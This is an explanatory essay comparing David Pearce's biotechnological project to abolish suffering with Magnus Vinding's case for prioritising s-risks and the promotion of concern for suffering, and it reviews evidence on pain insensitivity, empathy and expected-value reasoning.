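# Magnus Vinding on David Pearce's Project to Abolish Suffering

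## Pearce's proposal and what Vinding accepts in it

David Pearce, a British philosopher, has argued since 1995 that we can and should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. The Danish writer Magnus Vinding shares that goal, but thinks people trying to reduce suffering should put most of their effort elsewhere, above all into preventing futures that would contain vast amounts of suffering.

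Pearce first proposed what he calls the abolitionist project in a manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. BLTC Research, the network of websites he set up in the same year, publishes it. The project covers every kind of unpleasant experience, from agony to petty disappointment, in every species that can feel. The manifesto's abstract, which Pearce has updated over the years, describes the ultimate objective as a world "in which no experience falls below hedonic zero", the point where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Pearce is a negative utilitarian who believes that our overriding duty is to minimise suffering. He also thinks that people with quite different moral views have reason to support the project, since anyone whose hand is on a hot stove understands why agony should stop.

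### Natural selection and the set-point

Pearce sets out the clearest short version of his argument in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), which comes from talks he gave in Oxford and elsewhere. He begins with evolution, arguing that anxiety, jealousy, sadness and pain exist because each once prompted behaviour that helped our ancestors' genes to spread. On this account, natural selection favours feelings only for the behaviour they prompt. It does not favour lasting contentment for its own sake, and dissatisfaction motivates animals to do a great deal.

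Pearce thinks that improving the world around us cannot completely abolish suffering, because each person has a partly heritable set-point of well-being and tends to drift back to it after good or bad events. He cites twin studies, as well as research suggesting that people paralysed in all four limbs by an accident are typically about as happy six months later as they were before it. He doubts that modern people feel better on average than hunter-gatherers did, and expects that wealth, eternal youth or a perfect society would make little difference to how people feel.

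This is the weaker half of his case, and he concedes that the claim is hard to prove without better brain scanning. Twin studies measure how much of the difference between people living in roughly similar conditions genes explain, so they do not set a limit on what new conditions could do. *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, an unsigned successor manifesto on Pearce's site, puts the heritable share of the variation in well-being at 40 to 50 percent, spread over thousands of genetic variants with small effects. On those figures, genes matter a lot, but at least half the variation has other sources, and changing any one variant would do little.

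### Gradients of bliss

Pearce proposes hedonic recalibration, which would raise the hedonic set-point but keep the ups and downs. If a person's moods now range from −10 to +10, adding 30 to each would shift the range to +20 to +40. The ranking of experiences and the distances between them would stay the same, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart. A burn would still feel far worse than a warm bath, but it would no longer feel bad. Pearce calls such signals "gradients of bliss". He argues that a creature has to register differences to respond intelligently, and that its absolute position on the scale adds no information.

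The arithmetic works, but whether brains work that way is an empirical question. Pain not only informs but also seizes attention and gets the hand off the stove, and it is not obvious that a drop from +40 to +20 would do the same. Pearce's best evidence is a small minority of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are exceedingly happy all the time, though happier at some times than at others, and tend to be energetic and productive. Their example suggests that a high baseline is compatible with sensible behaviour. But they still feel pain, so their example cannot show that a mind could do without it.

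### The tools

*The Abolitionist Project* considers three tools. The first is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. The brain builds up no tolerance to it, so it is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. Pearce still rejects it as a general solution because uniform bliss removes sensitivity to one's surroundings, and because wireheads show no interest in raising children, so natural selection would work against the practice.

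Pearce next imagines future drugs that lift mood for life without the fog of opiates or the recklessness of mania, and he expects them to stay useful for fine, reversible adjustments. But relying on them would mean dosing every child from birth. He would rather children were born disposed to good mental health, so he turns to genetic engineering, including germline changes, which parents pass on to their descendants. Parents would begin by screening embryos. Later they might add extra copies of the gene combinations that make people hyperthymic.

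For farmed animals, Pearce expects cultured meat to displace factory farming once it is cheaper and tastes better. For wild animals, he proposes redesigning ecosystems, rewriting the vertebrate genome, and using long-acting contraception instead of predation and famine to limit populations. He told H+ Magazine (2009) that he could not see how to extend the project to the whole living world until he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology. From 2016 he also proposed gene drives, which copy themselves from one chromosome to its partner so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half or so. In principle, releasing a modest number of animals with a gene drive could spread a variant for milder pain through a whole sexually reproducing species.

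Pearce expects parents to drive the change in humans. Given a choice of genetic settings for mood, he thinks, most will choose a cheerful child, and over generations the variants behind depression and anxiety will become rarer. He admits that this "isn't a rigorous argument". For wild animals, he assumes only that people are weakly benevolent, which he illustrates with eggs. Most shoppers will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, but sales drop sharply if the difference is 20 pence. He argues that if technology makes compassion nearly free, even fairly indifferent people will go along with it, though he acknowledges that this is a large "if". Much of his later disagreement with Vinding concerns how far lower costs would overcome human indifference.

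According to Pearce's 2007 talk, suffering will become optional "over the next few centuries". *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay from his websites, says abolition will become feasible within a few centuries, but the last unpleasant experience might be millennia away. That experience might be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate. The 2026 successor manifesto tentatively places gene therapy for adults' baseline mood between 2040 and 2080 and says transforming wild nature will take centuries. It also notes that almost every jurisdiction able to regulate germline editing now prohibits it.

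### Mancini's earlier version

The physician Lewis Mancini published essentially the same idea as Pearce's theory of gradients of bliss five years before Pearce did, though not under that name. *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world without pain* (Mancini, 1990) starts from an inherited disorder that leaves people with little or no ability to feel pain, heat or cold. Mancini took the disorder as evidence that life need not be painful, and hypothesized that a mind with only varying degrees of pleasure could achieve everything adaptive that a mind with both pleasure and pain can.

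Mancini expected the genetic route to take thousands of years. He therefore urged researchers to concentrate on an electromagnetic or ultrasonic "brain pacemaker" that would work from outside the skull. He thought they could develop it within a few years, but they did not. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) finds the convergence between Mancini and Pearce striking, because Pearce knew nothing of Mancini's paper when he wrote his manifesto. Vinding also remarks on the gap between Mancini's thousands of years and Pearce's few centuries. The gap is partly due to comparing estimates of different things. Mancini was estimating how long the genetic approach would take to carry out, and Pearce's estimate of when the last unpleasant experience will occur can also extend to millennia.

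### Jo Cameron

Vinding considers Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher, the most tangible support for Mancini and Pearce. He calls her case "an early-stage proof of concept". Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. At 66 she had an operation at a hospital in Inverness on the base of her thumb, which patients normally find very painful afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol, even after the nerve block had worn off. Her experience of a hip replacement the year before had been much the same. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

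The explanation mainly involves an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the body that dampens pain and anxiety. Cameron has two genetic changes that leave her with less working FAAH. One is a common single-letter variant in the FAAH gene, present in about a quarter of all copies. The other is a rare deletion of some 8,000 DNA letters just beyond the gene, including the beginning of FAAH-OUT, a pseudogene (a near-copy of a working gene that yields no protein). Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. This pattern is consistent with her full condition requiring both changes, though one family is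 weak evidence.

It remained unclear how a deletion outside the FAAH gene could reduce that gene's activity. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in cultured human kidney cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. They traced the drop to the loss of a switch that boosts FAAH and the loss of the start of FAAH-OUT, whose RNA appears to keep the FAAH gene free of the chemical tags that silence genes.

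The team then compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. In hers, 797 genes were more than twice as active and 348 were less than half as active. One of the overactive genes, BDNF, is linked to mood. One of the underactive ones, ACKR3, makes a protein that clears away the body's own opioids. Nobody has yet checked whether her other tissues show the same changes, but the result is evidence against the idea of a single pain gene with a single effect.

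Cameron is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can lead a normal life without pain and anxiety. She has held down a job and raised two children, and Vinding adds that people describe her as exceptionally kind. But her case doesn't show how often such a genome would turn out well, because the doctors met a woman who had reached 66 in good health. Someone with the same genes who had died young of an unnoticed injury would never have come to their clinic.

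Cameron's case has a further limit as evidence for Pearce's proposal in particular, because she has lost pain without gaining a substitute for it. Habib and colleagues report that she often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed a burn, and that her hip joint had degenerated severely without hurting. Her wounds heal unusually fast, which must reduce the harm. She also has long-standing memory lapses. Her life is therefore good evidence that a person can flourish with very little suffering, but much weaker evidence that gradients of bliss could replace the function of pain.

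Drugs meant to copy her biology have mostly disappointed. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, reviewed trials of compounds that block FAAH. They found a modest benefit for people dependent on cannabis and none for post-traumatic stress or the pain of osteoarthritis. In one trial for depression, symptom scores fell by 6.5 points over six weeks on the drug and by 6.1 on a placebo. These results suggest that blocking one enzyme in an adult will not reproduce Cameron's condition. They do not rule out the genetic route, because taking a pill for a few weeks as an adult differs from having altered genes since conception.

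### Vinding's path and the terms of his agreement

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding recounts that he was once a classical utilitarian who believed that happiness and suffering are morally symmetric and that we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering. He dismissed arguments for giving suffering priority, mainly, he now thinks, because he avoided the subject and gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get. He came across Pearce's work around 2013. In 2017 he edited a collection of Pearce's writings, *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, and he later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation.

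Vinding now argues against making the abolition of suffering the main priority, but he gives Pearce much of the credit for changing his mind about suffering. In his 2021 essay *Priorities for reducing suffering*, he recalls that the promise of a world without suffering "gradually, albeit very slowly" eased his optimistic mind into taking suffering seriously. Without that "transitional bridge", he writes, he might have remained as opposed to such views as before.

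Suffering-focused ethics, which gives the book its title, is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not they also value other things. Negative utilitarianism is one of the stricter of these views. The book also introduces s-risks, or "suffering risks", which are the main reason Vinding's priorities differ from Pearce's. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything Earth could contain, for instance if a civilisation that cares little about suffering were to colonise space.

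Before he criticises Pearce, Vinding lists what they agree on:

- Minimising suffering should be our overriding moral aim.
- There is reason to be sceptical about digital sentience, the possibility that programs running on digital computers could have experiences, and at the least nobody should take it for granted.
- Ideally, human beings would put biotechnology to work to end suffering in every creature that can feel, "provided this is indeed the best way to minimize suffering".

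The condition attached to the last point follows directly from the first point. If the overriding aim is to minimise suffering, then abolition is a means to that aim, and a better means would replace it. As a negative utilitarian, Pearce has to accept the condition too, but he can dispute whether a better means exists.

The word "ideally" is just as important. An ideal for humanity describes what everyone should do together, with the resources of governments, laboratories and billions of people, while a priority for marginal resources describes how a particular group should use its next unit of money or effort, given what others are already doing. Vinding has in mind something like the thousand people most dedicated to reducing suffering, working in a world that will not follow their plan. Even if humanity ought to rewrite the genome, those thousand people might prevent more suffering by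 working on something else.

Vinding compares his position to that of animal advocates who focus on farm animals rather than pets. They do not want pets to suffer, but they think their limited money and time will prevent more suffering on farms. Similarly, Vinding considers advocacy for the abolitionist project quite beneficial, and probably much better than the vast majority of things people could do, but he doubts that it is among the very best.

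## From Tomasik's objections to Vinding's 2020 book: values before technology

Brian Tomasik, another of Pearce's allies, argued for different priorities before Vinding did. Tomasik writes about how to reduce suffering, and he credits *The Hedonistic Imperative* with helping to convince him that suffering is the most important altruistic cause. But *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (Tomasik, 2016) explains why he puts his own effort elsewhere. Vinding cites the essay several times in his book, and in 2021 he wrote that Tomasik had already made at least two of Vinding's four main points.

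### Tomasik's objections

Tomasik's most important reason is that he thinks machine intelligence will probably replace biological life. He puts the chance that most of Earth's biological life will disappear within a few centuries at more than 50 percent, and there would then be no biosphere left to redesign. If biology does survive, he argues, either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will be able to carry out Pearce's plan, or it will have advanced and people will be able to re-engineer ecosystems far more cheaply than we could. This argument for waiting leaves out the suffering in the meantime, and the fact that future engineers will have cheaper tools partly because people worked on them earlier.

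Pearce doubts that digital computers will ever be conscious. Tomasik replies that anyone who gives the idea some probability should take it seriously, because there might eventually be far more digital minds than biological ones. He also has an argument for people who are sure that only biological creatures can suffer. Evolution produced creatures that both enjoy and suffer, so Tomasik suspects that suffering may give some competitive edge. If it does, people who kept the capacity to suffer could out-compete people engineered to live on gradients of bliss, and suffering would return unless a single world power stopped the competition. He concludes that it probably matters more to influence who holds power in the future and what they value.

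The appeal to evolution is only suggestive. Natural selection can act only on variants that arise, so the absence of blissful species does not show that they would be outcompeted. The energetic, productive hyperthymic people Pearce describes are some evidence that they might not be.

Tomasik also worries that faster technology could do harm. Neuroscience that helps people feel better might speed up the development of powerful machine intelligence, or teach engineers how to build digital minds, some of which would suffer. Progress in biotechnology may raise the risk of catastrophes. And if parents choose more intelligent children, those children will speed up harmful inventions as well as useful ones. He thinks the overall effect is unclear. His more immediate objection is that work to make people happier already attracts plenty of money and talent.

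Vinding adopts this last point, along with a worry about empathy and a preference for spreading concern for suffering. He does not rely on Tomasik's forecast about machines, suffering's supposed competitive edge, or the dangers of faster technology. He shares some of Pearce's scepticism about digital sentience, and he expects future AI systems to be many and diverse, so he doubts that a few of them will decide everything. Pearce therefore cannot answer him simply by denying that computers can feel.

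### Values as the bottleneck

In chapter 13 of his book, Vinding draws on Pearce's own view that humanity's values are a bigger obstacle to abolition than the state of technology. Pearce has written that "technical feasibility differs from sociological plausibility". Vinding argues that if values are the bigger obstacle, people with limited resources should work on them directly, by getting humanity to give more priority to reducing suffering. Money for technology should follow, since people who care more about suffering will pay for whatever seems likely to reduce it. In 2021, Vinding developed a separate argument for the same conclusion, based on the scale of the worst possible futures.

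Showing that values are the main obstacle isn't enough to show that we should work on them, because the largest obstacle may also be the hardest to change. Technology can sometimes reduce the obstacle instead, as Pearce's example of the free-range eggs suggests. If cultured meat displaces ordinary meat, factory farms could close even if nobody became kinder.

Vinding partly concedes this. He notes that factory farming depended on many technologies, including big farms, trucks and slaughterhouses, and thinks that getting people to act on the concern for animals they already profess would probably have worked better than targeting any one technology. But in a footnote he calls it an open question whether campaigners can now reduce factory farming more by investing in alternatives to animal products or by changing people's values. He is more confident in changing values when wild animals and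 future minds are also considered, because a good argument against ignoring suffering applies to all of them, while a meat substitute helps only farmed animals.

### Promoting concern for suffering

In chapter 12 Vinding says that work on values would include making the philosophical case for giving suffering priority, producing documentaries about extreme suffering, and training compassion through meditation. Some of this work need not change anyone's values. He cites a large survey in which the most common answer, chosen by roughly a third of respondents, was that minimising suffering should be the main aim of a future civilisation. Far fewer people than that work on it, so he thinks the greatest gains may come from helping people act on what they already believe.

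He calls this strategy "uniquely robust", meaning he expects it to do good in almost any future. The reasoning comes from Tomasik. Someone who campaigns to prevent climate change might later learn that a warmer world would have contained less suffering, in which case the campaign did harm. People who care about suffering itself can change course when they learn something new. Vinding thinks even persuading people to care about more kinds of animals could backfire, because someone who believes wild animals mostly have good lives may want to bring many more of them into existence.

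Vinding adds that values seem to depend more on their particular advocates than inventions do on their particular inventors. Inventors have often reached the same result independently and almost simultaneously, and the convergence between Mancini and Pearce fits this pattern. The world's religions, by contrast, differ greatly in what they teach people to value. An extra advocate may therefore make more difference than an extra engineer.

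Some critics object that promoting one's own values is uncooperative, since it takes support away from other people's. Vinding replies, following John Stuart Mill, that people benefit from hearing the best case for a view even if they end up rejecting it. He also expects most people to agree, on reflection, that extreme suffering deserves more attention than it gets.

Robustness in this sense concerns the direction of the effect, and we can infer little from it about the size. Vinding doesn't estimate how many people a given amount of advocacy would persuade, and he leaves open which methods work best. He also warns that many people already focused on reducing suffering hold "dangerously naive" views, for instance by neglecting cooperation. If concern for suffering sometimes leads to reckless plans, spreading it is itself risky. Vinding's remedy is to teach cooperation alongside concern,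 so the strategy's robustness depends on how careful the people carrying it out are.

He also objects to focusing on technology because nobody yet knows what the crucial future technologies will look like. That is a good reason to hesitate before trying to shape inventions that don't exist yet. It is a weaker objection to Pearce's programme, which begins with embryo screening and gene editing, both of which already exist.

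### Would people who cannot suffer still care?

Vinding's next argument concerns compassion. Humans are the only agents who can systematically reduce or increase suffering. He sees a potentially "very great danger" in making them unable to feel it, because people who have suffered may care more about others who suffer. Tomasik had raised the same worry as a question for research, and allowed that the effect might be the opposite. Vinding cites three papers to support his argument.

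Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Elevated empathy in adults following childhood trauma*, surveyed two online samples of 387 and 442 adults. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy and reported whether, before adulthood, they had lost someone close, lived through a major upheaval between their parents, or experienced sexual trauma, violence or another upheaval. About four in five reported at least one such event. In the first sample, these participants scored higher than the rest on emotional empathy but not on total empathy. In the second, which used a different questionnaire, they scored higher overall.

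The differences were small. Trauma accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in emotional empathy in the first sample and 2.6 percent of the variation in overall empathy in the second. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that critics could say traumatised people merely believe they are more empathetic.

In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) also looked at behaviour. They asked 224 people online about past illness, violence, bereavement and other adversity, and invited them to give up to $1 of their $1.50 fee to the Red Cross. People who had been through more severe adversity rated themselves as more compassionate. People one standard deviation above average in compassion gave 25 cents more than people one standard deviation below. In a second study, 51 students watched an actor, posing as a fellow student who felt ill, agree to stay for 45 minutes of tedious work.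 Sixteen of them took on some of the work, and students who felt more compassion spent longer helping.

Lim and DeSteno thus link adversity to self-rated compassion, and compassion to helping. They note that they could not assign adversity at random, so some third factor might explain the link between adversity and compassion. Recent adversity went with less empathy, perhaps because people in a crisis are preoccupied with their own troubles. According to the British Psychological Society, their later work, *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity*, identified guilt as the key driver of the effect. If this holds up, it would help Vinding's case, since guilt is one of the unpleasant feelings that Pearce wants to abolish.

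In Vinding's third paper, the researchers did assign pain at random. Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015), in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, had Chinese students, 131 in the first experiment and 120 in the second, put a hand in ice water or warm water. The students then read about Heinz, who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife, and rated how moral the theft was. Students who had just been in pain judged him more leniently, slightly in the first experiment and much more in the second. This is better evidence that pain affects moral judgement, but the students were judging a fictional thief immediately afterwards. Pain also doesn't always make people more lenient. In *Pain modulates brain potentials and behavioral responses*, 34 participants received capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, on one day and hand cream on another. When in pain,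 they punished unfair behaviour more and compensated for it less.

Newer reviews of childhood abuse and neglect mostly go against Vinding. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Does Child Maltreatment Reduce or Increase Empathy?*, combined 24 studies of 22,580 people and found that maltreatment went with somewhat less empathy (a correlation of −0.15, where 0 means no link). Meng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Association between childhood maltreatment and empathy*, found a correlation of −0.08 across 46 studies. Maltreated people in those studies tended to feel more distress when others were in trouble, but less concern for them. The broader review *Early Life Adversity and Empathy* covers 43 articles, of which 15 link early adversity to more empathy, 19 to less, and 12 to no difference, with some articles counted in more than one group. The findings may conflict partly because researchers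 count different things as suffering. Greenberg and colleagues included bereavement and divorce, which can happen in a loving family, while the reviews by Zhang's and Meng's teams cover abuse and neglect.

Vinding's best support comes from a study of what people do, *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (Nakamura, Woodberry and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey of 202,898 people. Those who reported physical or sexual abuse in childhood were 11 percent more likely than others to say they had given to charity in the past month, and 11 percent more likely to say they had helped a stranger. But people who had attended religious services weekly at age 12 were 33 percent more likely to report giving, and 19 percent more likely to report helping, than people who had never attended. These are correlations too, but they suggest that even if suffering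 does make people more generous, other experiences can as well.

Even a firm correlation would not establish Vinding's conclusion, because these studies compare people who have suffered more with people who have suffered less, and all of them can suffer. Evidence about people who cannot suffer is limited to a few cases such as Jo Cameron's, and Vinding concedes that her case alone disproves the claim that people need pain to be empathetic. Pearce's programme would also take generations, so campaigning for it today would not soon leave the world's decision-makers unable to suffer.

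A more modest version of the argument still holds. Nobody knows how humans would treat animals if no human had ever felt agony, and a genetic change could be hard to undo once most people had inherited it. This is a reason to strengthen compassion before weakening the capacity to suffer. Vinding says that anyone who pushes for genetic changes in humans should probably aim mainly at traits such as compassion and prudence, though he thinks the controversy around genetic engineering makes it doubtful whether anyone should push for it at all. Tomasik suggests that technology to increase compassion might overcome the worry. Neither explains how to do this. Pearce could accept putting compassion first without giving up his goal, since Vinding agrees that minds without suffering could be far more compassionate than ours.

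### The uses of a bad mood

Vinding extends the argument to mild discontent. If bad moods make people better at preventing extreme suffering, he thinks, the path with the least suffering overall may include quite a lot of them. "If Atlas carries his responsibility best in a discontented state, so be it," he writes. His evidence is a passage from a 2001 review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which draws on experiments from the early 1990s. In one, researchers put participants in a good or a bad mood and gave them information about another person. Participants in a good mood processed it superficially, and those in a bad mood more carefully.

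This is weak support, because the experiment is more than thirty years old and reading carefully about another person is very different from judging well how to reduce suffering. Feeling bad can also make people less prudent. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Does pain make people short-sighted?*, ran three experiments, two with physical pain and one with psychological pain induced by a video. In all three, pain made participants more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

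Such experiments are also hard to use against hedonic recalibration, which would preserve the ups and downs of mood. An experiment on ordinary people cannot show whether careful thinking comes from feeling bad or from feeling worse than usual. If it comes from feeling worse than usual, a dip within a pleasant range might work just as well. Vinding accepts that people could in principle get the same benefits without bad moods, but he doubts that finding out how should be a main priority now. He thinks people reduce suffering more effectively if they lead fulfilled lives, and only wants them to be willing to make use of a bad mood occasionally.

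### Who is already working on it?

Vinding's remaining reason for not starting with human suffering is that humans already devote substantial resources to relieving it, while very few people work to make humanity care about all sentient beings. He therefore expects an extra hour or pound to achieve more in the neglected area. He cites Tomasik, who notes that there is already a lot of research on depression and that people in rich countries are willing to pay to feel better. Tomasik argues that drug companies would already have found improvements if they were easy to find. The disappointing trials of drugs that block FAAH fit this account.

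Neither Vinding nor Tomasik gives a spending figure, and a large total for medicine would not show that Pearce's project is well funded. Most medicine treats illness and injury, not the baseline mood of healthy people, and companies have little reason to develop germline changes that they could hardly sell anywhere legally. This part of Pearce's programme may therefore be much more neglected than human suffering in general. Tomasik expects the self-interest of the rich to drive the development of designer babies anyway. He also warns that lobbying against restrictions on research, such as those on psychedelics, would meet intense opposition, but this is an objection about how difficult the work is, not about how many people are already doing it.

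The neglectedness argument favours Pearce in the case of wild animals. Tomasik acknowledges that very few people are working on technology to improve animals' moods, but he objects that hardly anyone will pay for it. He observes that in 2016 campaigners could not even persuade governments to outlaw factory farming, and people were still debating whether to use gene drives against mosquitoes, although by his figures doing so could save over a million human lives a year. He finds it almost unimaginable that people would take greater risks for the sake of insects.

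Tomasik would rather work with human selfishness. He guesses that people may already have reduced the total suffering on Earth by about 10 percent by leaving less room for wild animals. He favours kinds of economic development that reduce the number of invertebrates further. He puts a question mark after the 10 percent, and the estimate also depends on whether invertebrates can suffer and how bad their lives are.

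His pessimism is also a problem for Vinding. If people's attitudes won't change enough for them to pay for happier animals, advocacy may not change them enough to achieve much else for animals either. Vinding is more hopeful, partly because of a 1996 poll in which 67 percent of Americans agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering is just as important as a person's. But factory farming continued, so people's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what they will give up.

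Advocacy could still be worthwhile without winning over a majority. Tomasik thinks promoting a focus on suffering will create more activists and thinkers, who can pursue many kinds of projects. He credits Pearce with an "enormous impact" of this kind.

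## The 2021 essay: why worst-case futures come first

Vinding's main argument against prioritising abolition concerns the vast amounts of suffering that the future could contain. It might seem to depend on digital minds, which Pearce thinks are impossible. Vinding questioned him about this in an interview published on 15 February 2021, *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*. The binding problem is the puzzle of how billions of separate brain cells give rise to one unified experience, such as seeing a whole football match instead of scattered specks of colour. Vinding sums up Pearce's reasoning in four steps, and Pearce accepts the summary:

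1. Our minds are unified.
2. Minds are physical, and nothing exists over and above what physics describes.
3. So a unified mind must correspond to a unified physical state.
4. Only quantum coherent states, in which the parts of a system form a single whole, seem to be unified in the right way.

A digital computer works with separate bits. Pearce argues that even if each bit had a minimal experience, no program could combine those experiences into a mind. He calls the fourth step a conjecture, admits that it sounds crazy, and says experiments could refute it. Vinding is sympathetic and finds it hard to believe that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could form a mind by exchanging signals. But he notes that someone could accept the first three steps, stay agnostic about the fourth, and still doubt that today's computers can be conscious.

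Near the beginning of *Priorities for reducing suffering*, written later that year, Vinding says that views on digital sentience are unlikely to explain his disagreement with Pearce, since both of them are sceptical of it. He gives a further reason in his book, which is that s-risks can involve biological beings. People might take factory farming into space, or spread wildlife to other planets because they value nature. Vinding cites estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁶⁰ if minds can also run on other hardware. A future without digital minds could therefore contain vastly less life, but still far more than Earth could hold.

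Pearce and Vinding both doubt that computers can feel. If they are right, a civilisation could fill the galaxy with machines without causing any suffering. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, also notes in its discussion of the spread of wildlife that future civilisations might have only weak incentives to create biological life. The worst futures may therefore be less likely, which somewhat weakens the case for s-risks.

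### Where most of the suffering would be

In the essay, Vinding explains what he calls his most important point by comparing future suffering to tax revenue. A government that wants to raise as much money as possible should focus most on the rich, because they have most of the money. Similarly, people who want to prevent as much suffering as possible should focus most on the futures that contribute most to expected suffering, which is calculated by multiplying the suffering in each possible future by that future's probability and adding the results.

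Vinding thinks worst-case futures are those in which things go very wrong and suffering multiplies out of control. A future in which humanity abolishes suffering, and campaigners bring this about a century sooner, is "almost by definition" not one of them. Such campaigners would be improving a future that was already going fairly well.

Vinding had explained the limits of this kind of comparison in a November 2020 essay, which he later reprinted in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023). The richest 1 percent of Americans received only about 6 percent of all income in 2019, and the richest 20 percent received about half. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of it, and the poorest 60 percent owned less than 5 percent. A tax office with few staff could reasonably ignore the poor, but it would collect little if it visited only a handful of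 millionaires.

If future suffering follows a similar pattern, people trying to reduce it can give less attention to futures that contain little suffering, but they should not put all their effort into preventing one or two particular catastrophes. Nobody knows whether it does. Vinding sees that uncertainty as another reason to favour broad work, such as building a movement of people who care about suffering.

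The comparison has another limit. Rich people may be good at avoiding tax, so a tax office has to consider how much it can collect from them. Likewise, a terrible future deserves priority only if people today can do something about it.

### The case for taking s-risks seriously

In chapter 14 of his book, Vinding says that space could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever could. He bases this on Bostrom's figures for how many lives the universe could support. The figures don't measure how many of those lives would be bad or how likely such a future is.

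Vinding argues that the probability of a worst-case future is not negligible, because only two conditions would have to be met: our civilisation settles space on a large scale, and the settlers care too little about suffering. He points out that people are already working seriously on colonising Mars, and that humanity shows little concern for most of the beings that suffer today. The second condition does look easy to meet, but the first is harder to judge, since a settlement on Mars would be far smaller than what he has in mind.

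He adds that such a catastrophe could happen in many unrelated ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several. Suffering could be a side effect, for instance if a civilisation used sentient beings for labour or research. A sadistic ruler could cause it deliberately, or warring powers could inflict it as a tactic. It could also arise naturally on other planets, as it does among wild animals on Earth.

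Even if each route is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe may be substantial. If ten independent routes each had a 1 percent chance, the combined chance would be nearly 10 percent. But Vinding's routes are not fully independent, because on his account they all require large-scale settlement of space. Their combined probability therefore cannot be higher than the probability of settlement.

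Vinding's best evidence is that people have repeatedly caused suffering on a large scale relative to their resources, through genocide and through factory farming. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion a year by 2020. Few of the people involved wanted animals to suffer. They wanted cheap meat, and new technology let them produce more of it. This precedent makes it plausible that indifference and technology together could cause enormous suffering again. It is weaker evidence that factory farming will spread into space, since cultivated meat may end the demand for farmed animals first.

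Vinding also cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that expansion into space would lead to lasting insecurity and conflict and make human extinction more likely. Vinding thinks Deudney's analysis deserves closer study, though he does not take it as settled. He warns against opposing space settlement dogmatically, because if compassionate people stayed on Earth, less compassionate people might settle space instead, and the result could be worse.

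### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a campaign for abolition has a 1 percent chance of bringing abolition forward by a century. If one unit is a century of Earth's suffering at its present level, the campaign prevents 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units on average.

Now suppose another campaign reduces the probability of a future containing 10 million units by one in a million. On average, it saves 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 units, a thousand times as many as the first campaign. The two campaigns would be equally good if the second reduced the probability by only one in a billion.

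This calculation leaves out any effect that the abolition campaign might have on the terrible future. If the abolition campaign also reduced the probability of that future by one in a million, it would save 10.01 units, and the other campaign would lose its advantage. If it were half as effective at preventing the terrible future, it would save 5.01 units, and the other campaign would save about twice as much. In either case, the result depends almost entirely on how well each campaign prevents the terrible future, and the date of abolition hardly affects it.

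Vinding's argument therefore needs the premise that some other kind of work prevents worst-case outcomes better than campaigning for abolition does. The size of the possible catastrophe cannot establish this, because it is the same for both kinds of work. One could dispute the premise by comparing suffering to smallpox, which nobody can accidentally carry into space once it no longer exists on Earth.

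Vinding grants that promoting abolition may help prevent worst-case outcomes. But he thinks it would be more promising to increase humanity's general willingness and ability to reduce suffering, and to direct that ability towards avoiding very bad outcomes. He thinks so because he expects them to come mostly from bad social and political dynamics. If so, work on politics and values would address the danger more directly than work on genes. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests reducing political polarisation, making democracies more stable so that malevolent people find it harder to take power, and promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

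This is a reasonable view, but Vinding presents it as his impression and does not compare the effects of the two kinds of work. He gives it some indirect support in his book, where he argues that avoiding a terrible future is easier than creating a utopia, because a utopia requires many things to go right at once. Abolishing suffering in every species would require the same. But campaigners for abolition might help prevent worst-case outcomes even if they never achieve complete abolition, so the difficulty of their final goal does not settle how useful their work is.

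### Sooner or never

Like Vinding's own comparison, the example assumes that abolition will happen anyway and that the campaign can change only its date. If abolition might never happen, a campaign that made it more likely could achieve much more. Suppose Earth remains habitable for another billion years, which is 10 million centuries, and suffering would otherwise continue at its present level. Abolishing it now would save 10 million units, as much as preventing the terrible future in the example. A campaign that raised the probability of abolition by one in a million would also save 10 units.

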